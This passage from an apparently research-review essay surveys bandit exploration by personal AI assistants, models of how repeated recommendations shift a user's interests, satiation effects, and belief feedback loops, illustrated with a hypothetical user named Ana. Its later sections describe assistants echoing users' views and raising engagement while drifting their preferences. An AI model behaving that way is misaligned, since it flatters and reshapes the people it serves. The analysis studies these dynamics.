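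By 2025, part of the problem seemed to be that models often failed to act on their own correct reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, yet 58% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy. Training smaller Gemma models on the rewards from such games lowered their regret. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that models built to reason at length mixed random exploration with exploration aimed at uncertain options, which made their choices more like people's.

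Reasoning helps models use evidence more than it helps them gather it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people and many models four buttons. One button came up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the odd one out. Presses earned nothing, so this was not a true bandit, but the design let the researchers separate bad sampling from bad conclusions. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from bad sampling by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

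The test in *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) is closer to Ana's situation because its options had names. It used three options and varied only their labels. When the labels were meaningless strings, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explored about as well as an upper confidence bound rule, while OLMo 3.1 did so less reliably. When the labels suggested which option was best, the models tended to choose it straight away. This worked well if the label was accurate but could go very badly if it was misleading. In a clothes recommendation task, OLMo 3.1 chose the worst item on almost every turn when that item was labelled "Highest". Gemini did much better with misleading rank labels, but its regret rose to nearly four times that of the upper confidence bound rule when misleading descriptions of the clothes replaced the labels.

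Ana's options always have meaningful names. A note in memory that she "follows central banks" makes an economics briefing sound right before anyone has tried an alternative, so memory may well have the same effect as a suggestive label. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more after negative rewards than after positive ones. Ana is usually content with style A, so a record of her mild approval may give the model little reason to try other styles.

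Simply adding a warning that labels might be misleading and an instruction to explore to the prompt made the models try clearly more of the options. This usually worsened their results when the labels were accurate and improved them when the labels were misleading, though the size of the effect varied a lot between tasks and models. The experiment had only ten runs per condition, and the models it tested are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may explore better without being told to.

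### Four weeks of health messages

Games can't show whether real people are better off when an assistant explores. Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, came closer with a field study in which 54 people, mostly students, got a message each day for 28 days encouraging them to exercise. Each message used one of four techniques: prompting people to track their own activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the downsides of inactivity, or comparing them with others. Each day, one of five systems, chosen at random, wrote a participant's message, and the participant rated how helpful the message was from 1 to 5.

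| System | Who chose the technique | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, random technique | Chance | 2.62 |
| Fixed text, bandit | Thompson sampling | 2.76 |
| Language model | The model | 3.79 |
| Language model with past messages | The model | 3.89 |
| Language model with bandit | Thompson sampling | 3.79 |

When the language model (GPT-4 Turbo) chose the technique itself, it stressed the benefits in 60–70% of its messages, even in the version that saw no past messages. Dropping the profile therefore doesn't guarantee variety, since a model can favor one technique without it. The bandits spread their messages more evenly across techniques, but adding a bandit to the language model left the average rating exactly the same.

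One reason is that the model's habit, stressing the benefits, was also the best-rated technique, so a bandit had little to improve on. Another is that each of the two bandits pooled the reactions of all participants and adjusted only for a few measured traits, such as confidence about exercising. If one person responded unusually well to being compared with others, for reasons those traits did not capture, the bandit could not learn this. There was also little data. The 941 rated messages come to about 17 per person, or between three and four per person for each system.

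The null result is loose as well. With standard errors of 0.08 on each average, a true difference of about 0.2 points in either direction would be compatible with the data. But that cuts both ways, because it means the bandit gave people a wider mix of techniques without any large cost in helpfulness. (The much lower ratings for fixed text say little about exploration. Song and colleagues note that those messages were shorter, and they could not respond to what people had written that day.)

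In interviews, participants valued the variety. One said that people left to choose would probably stick to one approach, and another found that comparison with others helped or hurt depending on mood. An average rating would hardly show such things. However, only nine people gave interviews, and they came from the 28 who stayed to the end.

*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FABLE, a bandit that learns from one person. It uses Thompson sampling to decide how an assistant uses memory, whether it looks things up or asks, and how it presents the answer. Because reactions are sparse, FABLE applies each one to related choices, so if Ana dislikes being asked for clarification in one setting, the assistant becomes less likely to ask in others. It also removes forbidden actions before it explores, so the assistant may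 try a new tone but may not skip a mandatory confirmation to see whether she minds. In simulated tasks, the assistant matched users' preferences better with FABLE than without it, but did not clearly complete more tasks.

### When greedy choice is enough

Some theorems suggest that an assistant may not need to explore at all. They concern contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a description of the situation before it chooses. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) assumes that each option's reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in that description, plus noise. It proves that if there are two options and the situations vary enough, a greedy learner's regret grows as slowly as any algorithm's can.

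The reason is easy to see in Ana's case. Suppose the assistant believes, partly wrongly, that style B suits only free mornings. On her next free morning it will use B because that looks best, and her reaction will correct its estimate for the other mornings too. Variety in her life does the exploring. Bastani and colleagues call the condition covariate diversity. If *X* is the list of numbers describing a morning, there must be some λ₀ > 0 such that for every list of weights *u*,

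$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0$$

If any rule divides mornings into two groups by a weighted sum of their features, the mornings in each group must still vary in every direction. The assistant's current estimates amount to such a rule, so each style gets used on a varied set of mornings whatever those estimates are.

The condition fails if the description contains a constant term, which allows one style to be better every morning. With some weights, every morning then falls on the same side, so the assistant never uses the other style. The theorem does not rule out what happened to Ana, whose assistant kept using headlines although B was better by 20 percentage points every day.

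Other studies also support greedy choice. According to Bastani and colleagues, Kannan and co-authors showed in 2018 that it can succeed even when an adversary picks the situations, as long as a little random noise then disturbs them. In the same year, Bietti and co-authors compared algorithms on 524 public data sets, and greedy choice beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. Slivkins and colleagues are more guarded, finding that greedy choice works when situations are diverse enough and rewards follow a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, but may fail when situations vary in only a few ways. It fails in almost every case if one can assume only that similar situations bring similar rewards.

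One person's life probably doesn't supply the necessary variety. In the model of Bastani and colleagues, a new individual arrives at every step, independent of the last, as customers do on a website or patients in a clinic. Ana's assistant sees the same woman at half past seven on most weekdays. There is some variation, because her workload changes, she has weekends and holidays, and the news is different every day. The result by Kannan and co-authors fits her better because it doesn't require independent situations, although an assistant would presumably learn slowly from small disturbances. Her requests for advice vary much more than her briefings, but the assistant probably learns little from her quarrel with her sister about how she likes her news. She also has far more than two kinds of briefing to choose from, and with more than two options, Bastani and colleagues guarantee only that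 a greedy algorithm succeeds with some probability.

They also propose a compromise called Greedy-First. The learner starts out greedy and keeps testing whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. It begins to explore only if the test fails, which happens when some option has not had a varied enough set of trials. Someone can then decide whether to explore that option or knowingly drop it. For Ana, the test would pick out style B, which had a single trial on one bad morning. The assistant could tell her so and ask whether she would like a week of longer briefings.

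## Models in which repeated exposure changes the user's interests

If Ana's interests stay fixed, the only purpose of exploration is to learn what they are. But the assistant's answers can also change her interests. After a month of briefings that lead with economics, she may be more interested in economics than before, or tired of it. Researchers have modeled both effects, and their models give different predictions about how a greedy assistant affects its user and how much exploration would help.

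### One subject every morning

Jiang and colleagues start with a case in which the system has no choice to make. The user gets the same item every time, where an item can be one article or a whole category such as economics. Her interest μ changes by an amount that depends on how interested she already is and on chance:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + f(\mu_t, \xi_t)$$

Here ξ is random noise, fresh at every step. Their degeneracy, in which interest moves without limit, comes in two strengths. Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

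$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} |\mu_t - \mu_0| = \infty$$

This means that it eventually passes every bound, though it may repeatedly return within it. It is strongly degenerate if the ordinary limit is infinite, so that it eventually passes any given bound and stays beyond it.

Write *F*(μ, *x*) for the probability that the change is at most *x* when interest stands at μ. Jiang and colleagues prove that interest is weakly degenerate if *F* is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ and there is some level μ∘ such that

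$$F(\mu, 0) < 1 \ \text{ for all } \mu \ge \mu_\circ, \qquad F(\mu, 0) > 0 \ \text{ for all } \mu \le \mu_\circ$$

Interest at or above that level always has some chance of rising, and interest at or below it always has some chance of falling.

That is a very weak condition. Suppose Ana's interest in economics loses a tenth of its value every morning and then changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. It will hover around zero and stray beyond ±0.5 on about 3% of mornings, which is not a runaway in the ordinary sense. The theorem still applies, because a bell curve has no outer limit and a further rise is always possible. Given endless time, her interest will pass any level, though reaching 2 would take far longer than the age of the universe.

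The theorem on strong degeneracy adds two conditions. No single change may be larger than some constant *c*, and there must be some ε > 0 for which the average change satisfies

$$\bar f(\mu) > \epsilon \ \text{ for all large enough } \mu, \qquad \bar f(\mu) < -\epsilon \ \text{ for all low enough } \mu$$

Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. The proof uses the outward drift, which gives interest a better than even chance of never returning to the middle once it has wandered far enough out. If it does return, it will wander out again, so it eventually leaves for good. Only this theorem describes a runaway. It also assumes what people worry about, that strong interest keeps growing and strong dislike keeps deepening, and a proof cannot show whether people are like that.

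The simplest version has no noise at all:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

Suppose Ana's interest in economics starts at 0.2 and each economics briefing raises it by 5% (*k* = 0.05, *b* = 0). After 50 exposures it is 0.2 × 1.05⁵⁰, or about 2.29. In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues convert interest μ into a click probability with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−μ). Ana's probability of clicking on an economics briefing therefore rises from 55% to 91%. If each briefing instead lowers her interest by 5% (*k* = −0.05), it falls to 0.015 after 50 exposures and her click probability falls to just over 50%, which in this model means indifference.

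A constant term creates a tipping point. With *k* = 0.05 and *b* = −0.02, interest stays constant only if it starts at 0.4. After fifty briefings, a user who starts at 0.6 reaches 2.69, and one who starts at 0.2 falls to −1.89. Two people with fairly similar tastes could therefore end up far apart after identical briefings.

Jiang and colleagues let a user's interest in a topic such as economics grow without limit, which is unrealistic, but they show that their results also hold on a bounded scale, where degeneracy means getting ever closer to one end. Their more important assumption is that the way the user responds to an item drives interest toward an extreme, and that the system affects only how fast this happens, by showing the item more or less often.

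### What the choice of algorithm changes

To see how much the speed can vary, Jiang and colleagues compared five algorithms in a simulation with one user and 100 items. The system shows the user five items at each of 5,000 steps. Each item has its own step size δ, between −0.01 and 0.01. A click adds δ to her interest in the item, and showing the item without getting a click subtracts δ. Her interest in items that aren't shown doesn't change.

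| Algorithm | What it shows | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | The five items with the largest δ | Fastest |
| Oracle | The five items she likes most, known exactly | Second |
| Thompson sampling | The five highest random draws from its beliefs | Third |
| Upper confidence bound | Untried items first, then the five with the best optimistic estimates | Fourth |
| Random | Any five | Slowest |

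Under every policy except random choice, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. The Optimal Oracle, which changes users fastest, also collects the most clicks in the long run, so in this model a company that planned perfectly for long-term engagement would end up using it.

Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item in this simulation keeps moving further from where it started, but that is true of only about half the items. If δ is negative, a click lowers the user's interest. She usually clicks on such an item when she likes it, so her interest falls back, and usually doesn't when she dislikes it, so her interest recovers. These items meet the conditions for weak degeneracy but not those for strong degeneracy. This doesn't change the narrowing to five, because a system that favours whatever she currently likes will settle on items whose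 appeal grows.

The range of recommendations can also narrow without any change in the user's interests. Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated users of the film-rating site MovieLens who accepted every recommendation and gave exactly the rating the system had predicted, so the system was learning from its own predictions. The average distance between a user's films, measured on 1,128 descriptive tags, fell from 6.75 before the simulation to 6.30 among the tenth round's recommendations. By the fortieth round, one user's recommendations had gone from a wide mix to mostly science fiction and war. Noordeh and colleagues also tried to restore one user's variety by altering that user's ratings, including by giving high ratings to films as different as possible from the user's history, but none of their methods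 had much effect.

### Exploration slows the drift

In the simulation of Jiang and colleagues, more exploration generally slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even random choice shows each item one time in twenty, so items with a positive δ still drift without limit, but more slowly.

An exploration floor slows the growth of an interest in proportion to the floor's size. In the case where Ana's interest in economics grows by 5% with each briefing, if the assistant leads with something else on 5% of mornings, her interest reaches 2.29 after about 53 mornings instead of 50. To double the time, the assistant would have to lead with other subjects on half of all mornings.

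A little exploration can make interests drift faster. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to the Oracle's perfect estimates, drift sped up at first and slowed only as they added more. The noiseless Oracle starts with the five items the user likes most on the first day, and these may have small step sizes. With noise, it also shows her other items, and those with large step sizes climb quickly into the top five and stay there. An assistant that explores a little beyond Ana's January favourites may therefore find the subject she can become obsessed with, when showing her only those favourites would have left her with milder interests.

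An assistant that explores to learn which subjects get the best reactions is searching for the most absorbing ones. If interest grows with exposure, the assistant will then strengthen the user's interest in those subjects by showing more of them. This affects what an exploration requirement should ask for.

### A limit on repetition

Of the remedies in the paper, only a limit on how many times the user ever sees each item can stop the drift altogether. This limit requires a steady supply of new items. If the system shows five items at a time and none may appear more than 50 times, it needs at least one new item every ten steps for as long as it runs. In simulations of 10,000 steps with a pool that grew in proportion to time, the drift stopped under random choice, the upper confidence bound rule and Thompson sampling. It continued under both Oracles, which kept showing old items even though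 new ones were available.

When the pool grew only as the square root of time, random choice and the upper confidence bound rule also seemed to level off, though probably only temporarily. In such a pool, the number of showings grows faster than the number of items, so the average item appears more and more often and no fixed limit can hold.

If Ana's interest in economics is what grows, then the item is the subject, not the individual story. News is therefore not an ideal case, because new stories arrive every morning but the supply of subjects is limited. A limit of 100 economics briefings would mean that the assistant could never mention interest rates again after 100 mornings.

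Much of an assistant's value lies in repetition. Zvi and Kaminka, in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), describe ElliQ, a commercial home robot that proposes activities to elderly people. Its roughly 150 activities range from conversation and games to health check-ins, and some are routine by design. ElliQ limits how often it proposes certain activities and how soon it repeats them, rather than setting lifetime limits, which would be absurd for health check-ins.

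In Jiang and colleagues' model, interest never fades between showings, so a frequency limit only slows the drift. If interest does fade, spacing out the showings can prevent runaway growth. Suppose each economics briefing raises Ana's interest by 5% and each morning without one lowers it by 2%. With economics every third morning, her interest grows by about 0.8% per cycle (1.05 × 0.98² ≈ 1.008). With economics every fourth morning, it shrinks by about 1.2% per cycle. A sensible limit therefore depends on how quickly interest fades between showings.

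### When one interest grows at the expense of others

Jiang and colleagues treat interests as independent, so Ana can become obsessed with economics without caring any less about science. In the model of Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, interests compete. A user's preferences are an arrow *p* of length 1 in a space with one dimension for each feature an item can have, such as economics or science. Each item is an arrow *q*, also of length 1. Her affinity for an item is the inner product *p*ᵀ*q*, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After she has consumed item *q*, her preferences become

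$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1} \rVert}$$

where η sets how strongly one item affects her. If she likes the item, her arrow turns towards it. If she dislikes it, the arrow turns away. Because its length is always 1, turning towards economics means turning away from something else.

Suppose the system shows the same item every time. Writing *a* for her affinity for it, and keeping η constant, Dean and Morgenstern's proof gives

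$$\frac{1}{a_t^2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(\frac{1}{a_0^2} - 1\right)$$

(The displayed version of their result has *t* where the proof has 2*t*.) The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so affinity approaches 1 if it started above zero and −1 if it started below. Suppose Ana starts with an affinity of 0.5 for an economics briefing, and η = 0.1.

| Mornings | Affinity for the briefing | Similarity to her original preferences |
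|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.995 | 0.58 |

Within a month, her liking for the briefing is close to the maximum possible, and her preferences have turned by 54 degrees.

This makes the assistant's job nearly trivial if its reward is how much she likes what it gives her. Regret here is the shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1, added up over time. With the numbers above, it totals about 4.5, however many years the assistant runs. In a bandit with fixed rewards, an assistant that always gives the same second-best answer loses a little more every day. The assistant also needs to know very little about her, because even if her affinity for a briefing starts at only 0.05, it reaches 0.9 after 39 mornings. If the assistant doesn't know whether she leans towards an item or away from it, it only has to explore enough to find out. Dean and Morgenstern show that it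 can pick one of two suitably opposed items, watch her reactions for a while and switch if they are negative on balance. Its regret then grows only with the logarithm of time.

One consequence is called mode collapse. If each user gets the available item nearest their interests, everyone near that item ends up with the same preferences. For example, a thousand readers with different interests within economics would all come to like the same standard economics briefing.

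In both models, the user's reactions improve while the system is changing her. Ana's clicks rise from 55% to 91%, or her affinity from 0.5 to 0.995, so a developer who tracked satisfaction would think the product was serving her better. The same can happen with opinions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a 2021 model by Rossi and co-authors in which one user's opinions grow more extreme, which increases engagement. Low regret can also hide such changes, which is one reason Agarwal and Brown had to choose their benchmark carefully in their work on guarantees for users whose preferences adapt.

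The users in these models are also passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences. Ana could do that by skipping economics for a week, but she would first have to notice her tastes shifting, and the assistant might conclude that she had lost interest in the subject.

### Keeping preferences where they began

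If liking is a poor goal, a developer could instead try to leave the user's preferences unchanged. Dean and Morgenstern define a second reward, *p*ₜᵀ*p*₀, the similarity between her current and original preferences. Showing Ana the same briefing every day did well under the first reward but does badly under this one, eventually losing about 0.5 per day, or more than 180 a year. Always showing the available item closest to her original preferences doesn't solve the problem, because repeating any item that doesn't match them exactly shifts her preferences towards it.

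Their solution is to choose at random among items on different sides of her, so that the pulls cancel out. The system draws item *i* with probability αᵢ, and the average effect on her preferences depends on the matrix

$$\Sigma = \sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i q_i^\top$$

With high probability, her preferences converge to this matrix's dominant eigenvector, the direction in which the combined pull is strongest. The task is to choose the probabilities so that this direction is *p*₀. Regret then grows only logarithmically with time.

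Suppose Ana likes economics and science equally, so that her arrow lies halfway between them. She will stay there if two blended briefings, one tilted 30 degrees towards economics and the other 30 degrees towards science, each appear on half of all mornings. This is because the pull along her own direction, 0.75 (cos² 30°), is stronger than the pull across it, 0.25. If she instead receives a pure economics briefing and a pure science briefing equally often, each lies 45 degrees from her and both pulls are 0.5, so nothing in the model brings her back to her original mix after a run of economics. With items 60 degrees away, the pull across her direction is the stronger one, and she drifts away from the middle.

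The policy depends on three demanding conditions. Suitable items must exist around the user's starting point. Her sensitivity to each new item must decline over time, roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, because with constant sensitivity her preferences never settle. The system must also know her starting point, and every item it shows to find this out shifts her preferences a little. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a system can in principle work out her starting point locally from exact reactions if the items cover every dimension. They leave noisy reactions, the only kind Ana gives, to future work.

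Even a perfect version would keep Ana at 25, this time deliberately, because it counts any new interest of hers as a loss.

### When repetition bores

In everyday life, people often like something less after they have had a lot of it. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each arm *k* a satiation level *s* that rises with use and decays with rest. Leaving out noise,

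$$s_{k,t} = \gamma_k\,(s_{k,t-1} + u_{k,t-1}), \qquad \text{reward} = b_k - \lambda_k\, s_{k,t}$$

where *u* is 1 if the system chose the arm at that step and 0 otherwise, *b* is the reward when the user is fresh, γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, and λ is how much satiation hurts.

If *b* = 1, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 for all four of Ana's subjects and economics leads every day, its reward falls from 1 towards 0.6. If the four subjects take turns, each one's reward stays at about 0.97. A greedy assistant given these numbers will rotate without any instruction to explore, because after one morning of economics the other subjects have higher rewards. Leqi and colleagues prove that when all arms are identical and there is no noise, the greedy policy cycles through them and no other policy does better.

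The result depends on the arms being alike, because boredom corrects a greedy assistant only if it lowers the favourite's value below that of the alternatives. Suppose there are only two subjects, and science is worth 0.5 when fresh while economics is still worth 1. Economics never falls below 0.6, so the greedy assistant shows it every day. Two mornings of economics followed by one of science would do better, averaging 0.66. The assistant doesn't choose this schedule because economics is the better choice on any single morning, and the gain from science comes later, when Ana returns to economics rested.

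Some of this appears in real ratings. *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (Warlop, Lazaric and Mary, 2018) sorted MovieLens ratings by how much of the same genre the user had recently rated. Ratings for comedy, action and thrillers fell steadily with recent exposure. Ratings for drama first rose and then fell, as if people were acquiring a taste and then tiring of it. The evidence is indirect, since the site records when people rated a film rather than when they watched it. The curves also average over all users, so part of the pattern may come from differences between people who binge and people who don't.

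Warlop and colleagues also built a simulator from 15 days of advertising clicks by people shown the output of two recommendation systems. Always using the better system gave 46% more clicks than always using the weaker one. With full knowledge of the click rates, switching greedily between the two gave 61% more clicks than the weaker system alone, and planning ahead gave 95% more. If people respond this way, an assistant could offer more variety than a greedy one and also get better reactions.

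Some evidence comes from ElliQ, an assistant that serves one person. Over eight weeks with 34 test users, a bandit constrained by the company's limits on repetition raised the share of proposals users accepted from 61% to 68.9%. The share under the earlier hand-written rules was 64.7%. Zvi and Kaminka take this as a sign of how much boredom matters. But the company's limits seem to have applied under the old rules too, in which case the improvement would come mostly from the bandit's learning.

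They also designed a bandit that learns a separate limit for each user and activity. In simulation, users accepted an average of 4.6 activities per session when the bandit learned the minimum gap between repeats, compared with 2.5 under ordinary Thompson sampling. The preferences came from 117 real users, but the researchers drew most of the boredom thresholds at random, so the result shows that the method can find such thresholds if they exist. Even the quicker version took an average of 562 sessions, which would be about a year and a half for Ana's assistant at one briefing a day.

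A user can get bored with a topic in the short term while growing more interested in it over a longer period. Warlop and colleagues point out that a bored user may like a genre as much as ever but want it less often. Ana could be sick of economics by Friday and still be far more interested in it at the end of the year than at the start. In that case, an assistant that left out economics at weekends would get better reactions and might still deepen her interest over the year.

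### A test of fixed preferences

Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether people's preferences stay fixed during a bandit experiment. They paid crowdworkers in the United States to read 50 newspaper comics and rate each from 1 to 9, which took under half an hour. The comics came from five series: family, office, gag, conservative political and liberal political. Of the 316 people whose data they kept, 40 saw the series in rotation and 38 saw ten comics from one series, then ten from the next, and so on. Both groups read the same 50 comics, so if preferences were fixed, each series should have got about the same average rating in either order.

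Rotation raised the average for three of the five kinds of comics, by 0.57 points for the liberal political comics, 0.45 for the conservative ones and 0.29 for the family ones. The differences for the other two were small enough to be due to chance.

Preferences differed by how often people read comics, which the overall averages did not show. People who read comics less than daily preferred rotation for all five series, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, while daily readers preferred the blocks for all five, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. If this holds up, the same change of policy would please one user and annoy another, and an average over users would be a poor guide to Ana's preferences. But the groups had only 16 to 23 people, and the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling single ratings, as though one person's ratings were independent, so the true margins are probably much wider.

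General tiredness could also explain part of the main result. In the blocked order, each series filled one fixed stretch of the session, so a tired reader might give lower ratings to whichever came last, even if they weren't tired of that series in particular. Under either explanation, Leqi and colleagues have good grounds for doubting that ratings stay fixed for even half an hour. But the models of runaway interest describe lasting changes, and the study cannot show whether anyone developed a lasting interest in political cartoons.

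The experiment also provides weak evidence that users' reactions can differ from their considered judgement. Participants whose comics were chosen by an upper confidence bound algorithm gave slightly higher total ratings than those who picked their own series (324 against 319). But when asked afterwards whether the sequence had captured their preferences well, 75% of the first group said yes, compared with 81% of those who picked their own. These differences are small, and the researchers present them as exploratory.

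Removing economics from Ana's briefings for a month and then bringing it back could show whether her interest had grown or she had become bored. If she had only been bored, her reaction should return to about where it started. If the briefings had built up an interest, she should be keener than she was before she had the assistant, at least for a while.

Current tests of assistants are not designed to measure how repeated exposure changes a user's interests. In the benchmark of *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a plan written before the conversations begin lists each change in a simulated user's preferences, with the old value, the new value and the session after which the change takes effect. The benchmark can therefore test whether an assistant notices a change, but nothing the assistant does can cause one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered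 Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the field has no real-world benchmarks for how users' preferences develop over the long term. Nobody has therefore measured the growth rate *k* in Ana's example for a personal assistant, although nearly everything in these models depends on it.

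## Models in which user and assistant confirm each other's beliefs

Ana can be wrong about what another employer would pay her, in a way she can't be wrong about liking economics. If she and her assistant discuss a question like her pay for weeks, each may become more certain because the other agrees, even though neither has learned anything new. Several models describe how this could happen, and they differ in how much trust or flattery is needed.

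### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model of Qiu and colleagues, several parties try to estimate the same unknown number. Suppose Ana and her assistant are estimating the salary she could get elsewhere. Each day she sees one job advert and the assistant finds another, and the advertised salaries scatter around the true figure. Each keeps a private estimate, which is the average salary in the adverts they found themselves. Each also hears the other's overall estimate from the day before and how sure the other is of it, and combines that estimate with their own private one.

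On Monday Ana says €60,000. On Tuesday the assistant gives a figure near €60,000, partly because she said so, and she takes it as a second opinion. On Wednesday the assistant learns that she has become more confident, and it becomes more confident too. From Tuesday on, each report partly repeats the listener's own earlier view, but the listener counts it as new evidence.

Confidence here means precision, the reciprocal of an estimate's variance. Two independent adverts give twice the precision of one. If *p* is the precision that either side has earned from its own adverts, then the precisions *q* that Ana and the assistant claim overall are

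$$q^{\text{Ana}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{asst}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{asst}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_1\, q^{\text{Ana}}_t$$

The trust weight λ₂ is how much Ana trusts the assistant's stated confidence, and λ₁ is how much the assistant trusts hers. A weight of 0.5 means treating the other's report as half as precise as stated, a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own view, and a weight above 1 means trusting it more.

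In the general version, one language model exchanges beliefs with many users who never talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's combined estimate fails to converge to the truth, with probability 1, if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

*N* counts all the parties including the language model, so *N* − 1 is the number of users. If the left-hand side is 1 or less, all the estimates converge to the truth. (The printed theorem refers to the private estimates, which always converge. The proof concerns the combined ones.)

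With one user, *N* is 2 and the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself. If both weights are 0.9, the product is 0.81, and an old view loses about a fifth of its influence each time it passes from one side to the other and back. Ana's estimate then approaches the true salary, but she still ends up far too sure of it. The equations imply that each side eventually claims ten adverts' worth of precision per day, although together they see only two adverts a day.

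If the weights are 1.2 and 0.9, their product is 1.08, and an old view grows by 8% on every trip round the loop. Real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the old view outgrows it. About half of the weight in Ana's final estimate rests on the adverts of the first 18 days and 90% on those of the first 60, so what she reads in the second year makes no noticeable difference.

"False" in the theorem means only that the final estimate isn't exactly right. If advertised salaries have a standard deviation of €10,000, Ana's estimate would typically be off by about €1,000 with weights of 1.2 and 0.9, because sixty days of adverts are quite informative. With weights of 2 on each side, the first few days largely determine her estimate, and the typical error is about €4,000. In both cases her confidence grows without limit, so just above the threshold, her inability to respond to a change in the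 job market is a worse problem than the error in her estimate.

### Whether one user would trust that much

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The language model gives each user a summary of the other 99 users' views, which already include what it told them earlier. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but in their formula lock-in depends on the number of users. With fixed weights, a private assistant that learns about a question only from Ana needs a product of weights 100 times as large for lock-in.

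It is less clear whether the weights would stay fixed as the number of users changes. As Qiu and colleagues point out, people may trust a poll of five million strangers less than a talk with five friends. A language model might likewise divide a fixed amount of trust among its users. The total, (*N* − 1)λ₁, would then not depend on the number of users, so a single user would be as exposed as a million users.

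An experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives some evidence about Ana's own weight. People made a forecast, saw advice and revised their forecast. The estimated weight on a personal AI's advice was 0.55, with the rest on the person's first forecast. If people regarded the two forecasts as equally precise, that corresponds to a λ₂ of about 1.2 (0.55/0.45). An alternative measure in the same experiment gives 0.41, or a λ₂ of about 0.7. These values lie on either side of 1, so the outcome would depend on the assistant's weight on Ana's word. For the product of the two weights to exceed 1, the assistant's weight would have to exceed about 0.8 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

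That weight probably depends on the subject. The assistant can look up salaries, so it doesn't need to rely on Ana's guess. But it knows only what she has told it about her quarrel with her sister, so a λ₁ of 1 or more seems quite possible there.

The two weights may also rise together. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant earns trust by staying close to the user's views, so the user relies on it more. Its growing influence then holds the user to the views the assistant first learned.

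Qiu and colleagues' theorem depends most on the assumption that a listener gives more weight to a speaker who claims more confidence. Because λ₂ multiplies the assistant's stated precision, an assistant that claims ever more confidence eventually outweighs the evidence from Ana's own adverts. If she instead always gave 41% of the weight to the assistant and 59% to her own evidence, however confident it sounded, her estimate would converge to the truth even if the assistant only repeated her last figure back to her.

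People may be closer to this second pattern. In the pension experiment of *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), most participants moved towards the AI's recommendation but still gave considerable weight to their first judgement. The paper also cites work in which people gave an algorithm's prediction only slightly more weight when it was more informative. Neither result comes from people who had used one assistant for years, and Ana may not keep her own evidence separate for that long. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the runaway version describes most users.

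Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, arrive at a similar product rule by another route. Their model has one user, whose conviction *H* is the logarithm of the odds she gives to the false view. Leaving the assistant aside, she tends to drift back towards indecision at a rate set by *r*. The assistant pushes her further in whatever direction she already leans, with a strength *a* that is the product of two gains, namely how much it echoes her and how much she enjoys being echoed:

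$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r\sinh H$$

If *a* is below 2*r*, she returns to indecision. If *a* is above 2*r*, indecision is unstable and she settles into one of two convictions, depending on which way she first leaned. Her certainty has a limit, unlike in Qiu and colleagues' model. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, for example, she ends up about 90% sure. In both models, either party can break the loop alone, because a product is small if either factor is small enough. But Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their gains to data, so the threshold can't be compared with any real assistant.

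### Simulated and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. Each simulated person's starting opinion came from a Reddit debating forum and concerned one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read people's opinions and formed its own, then the people heard it and revised theirs. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

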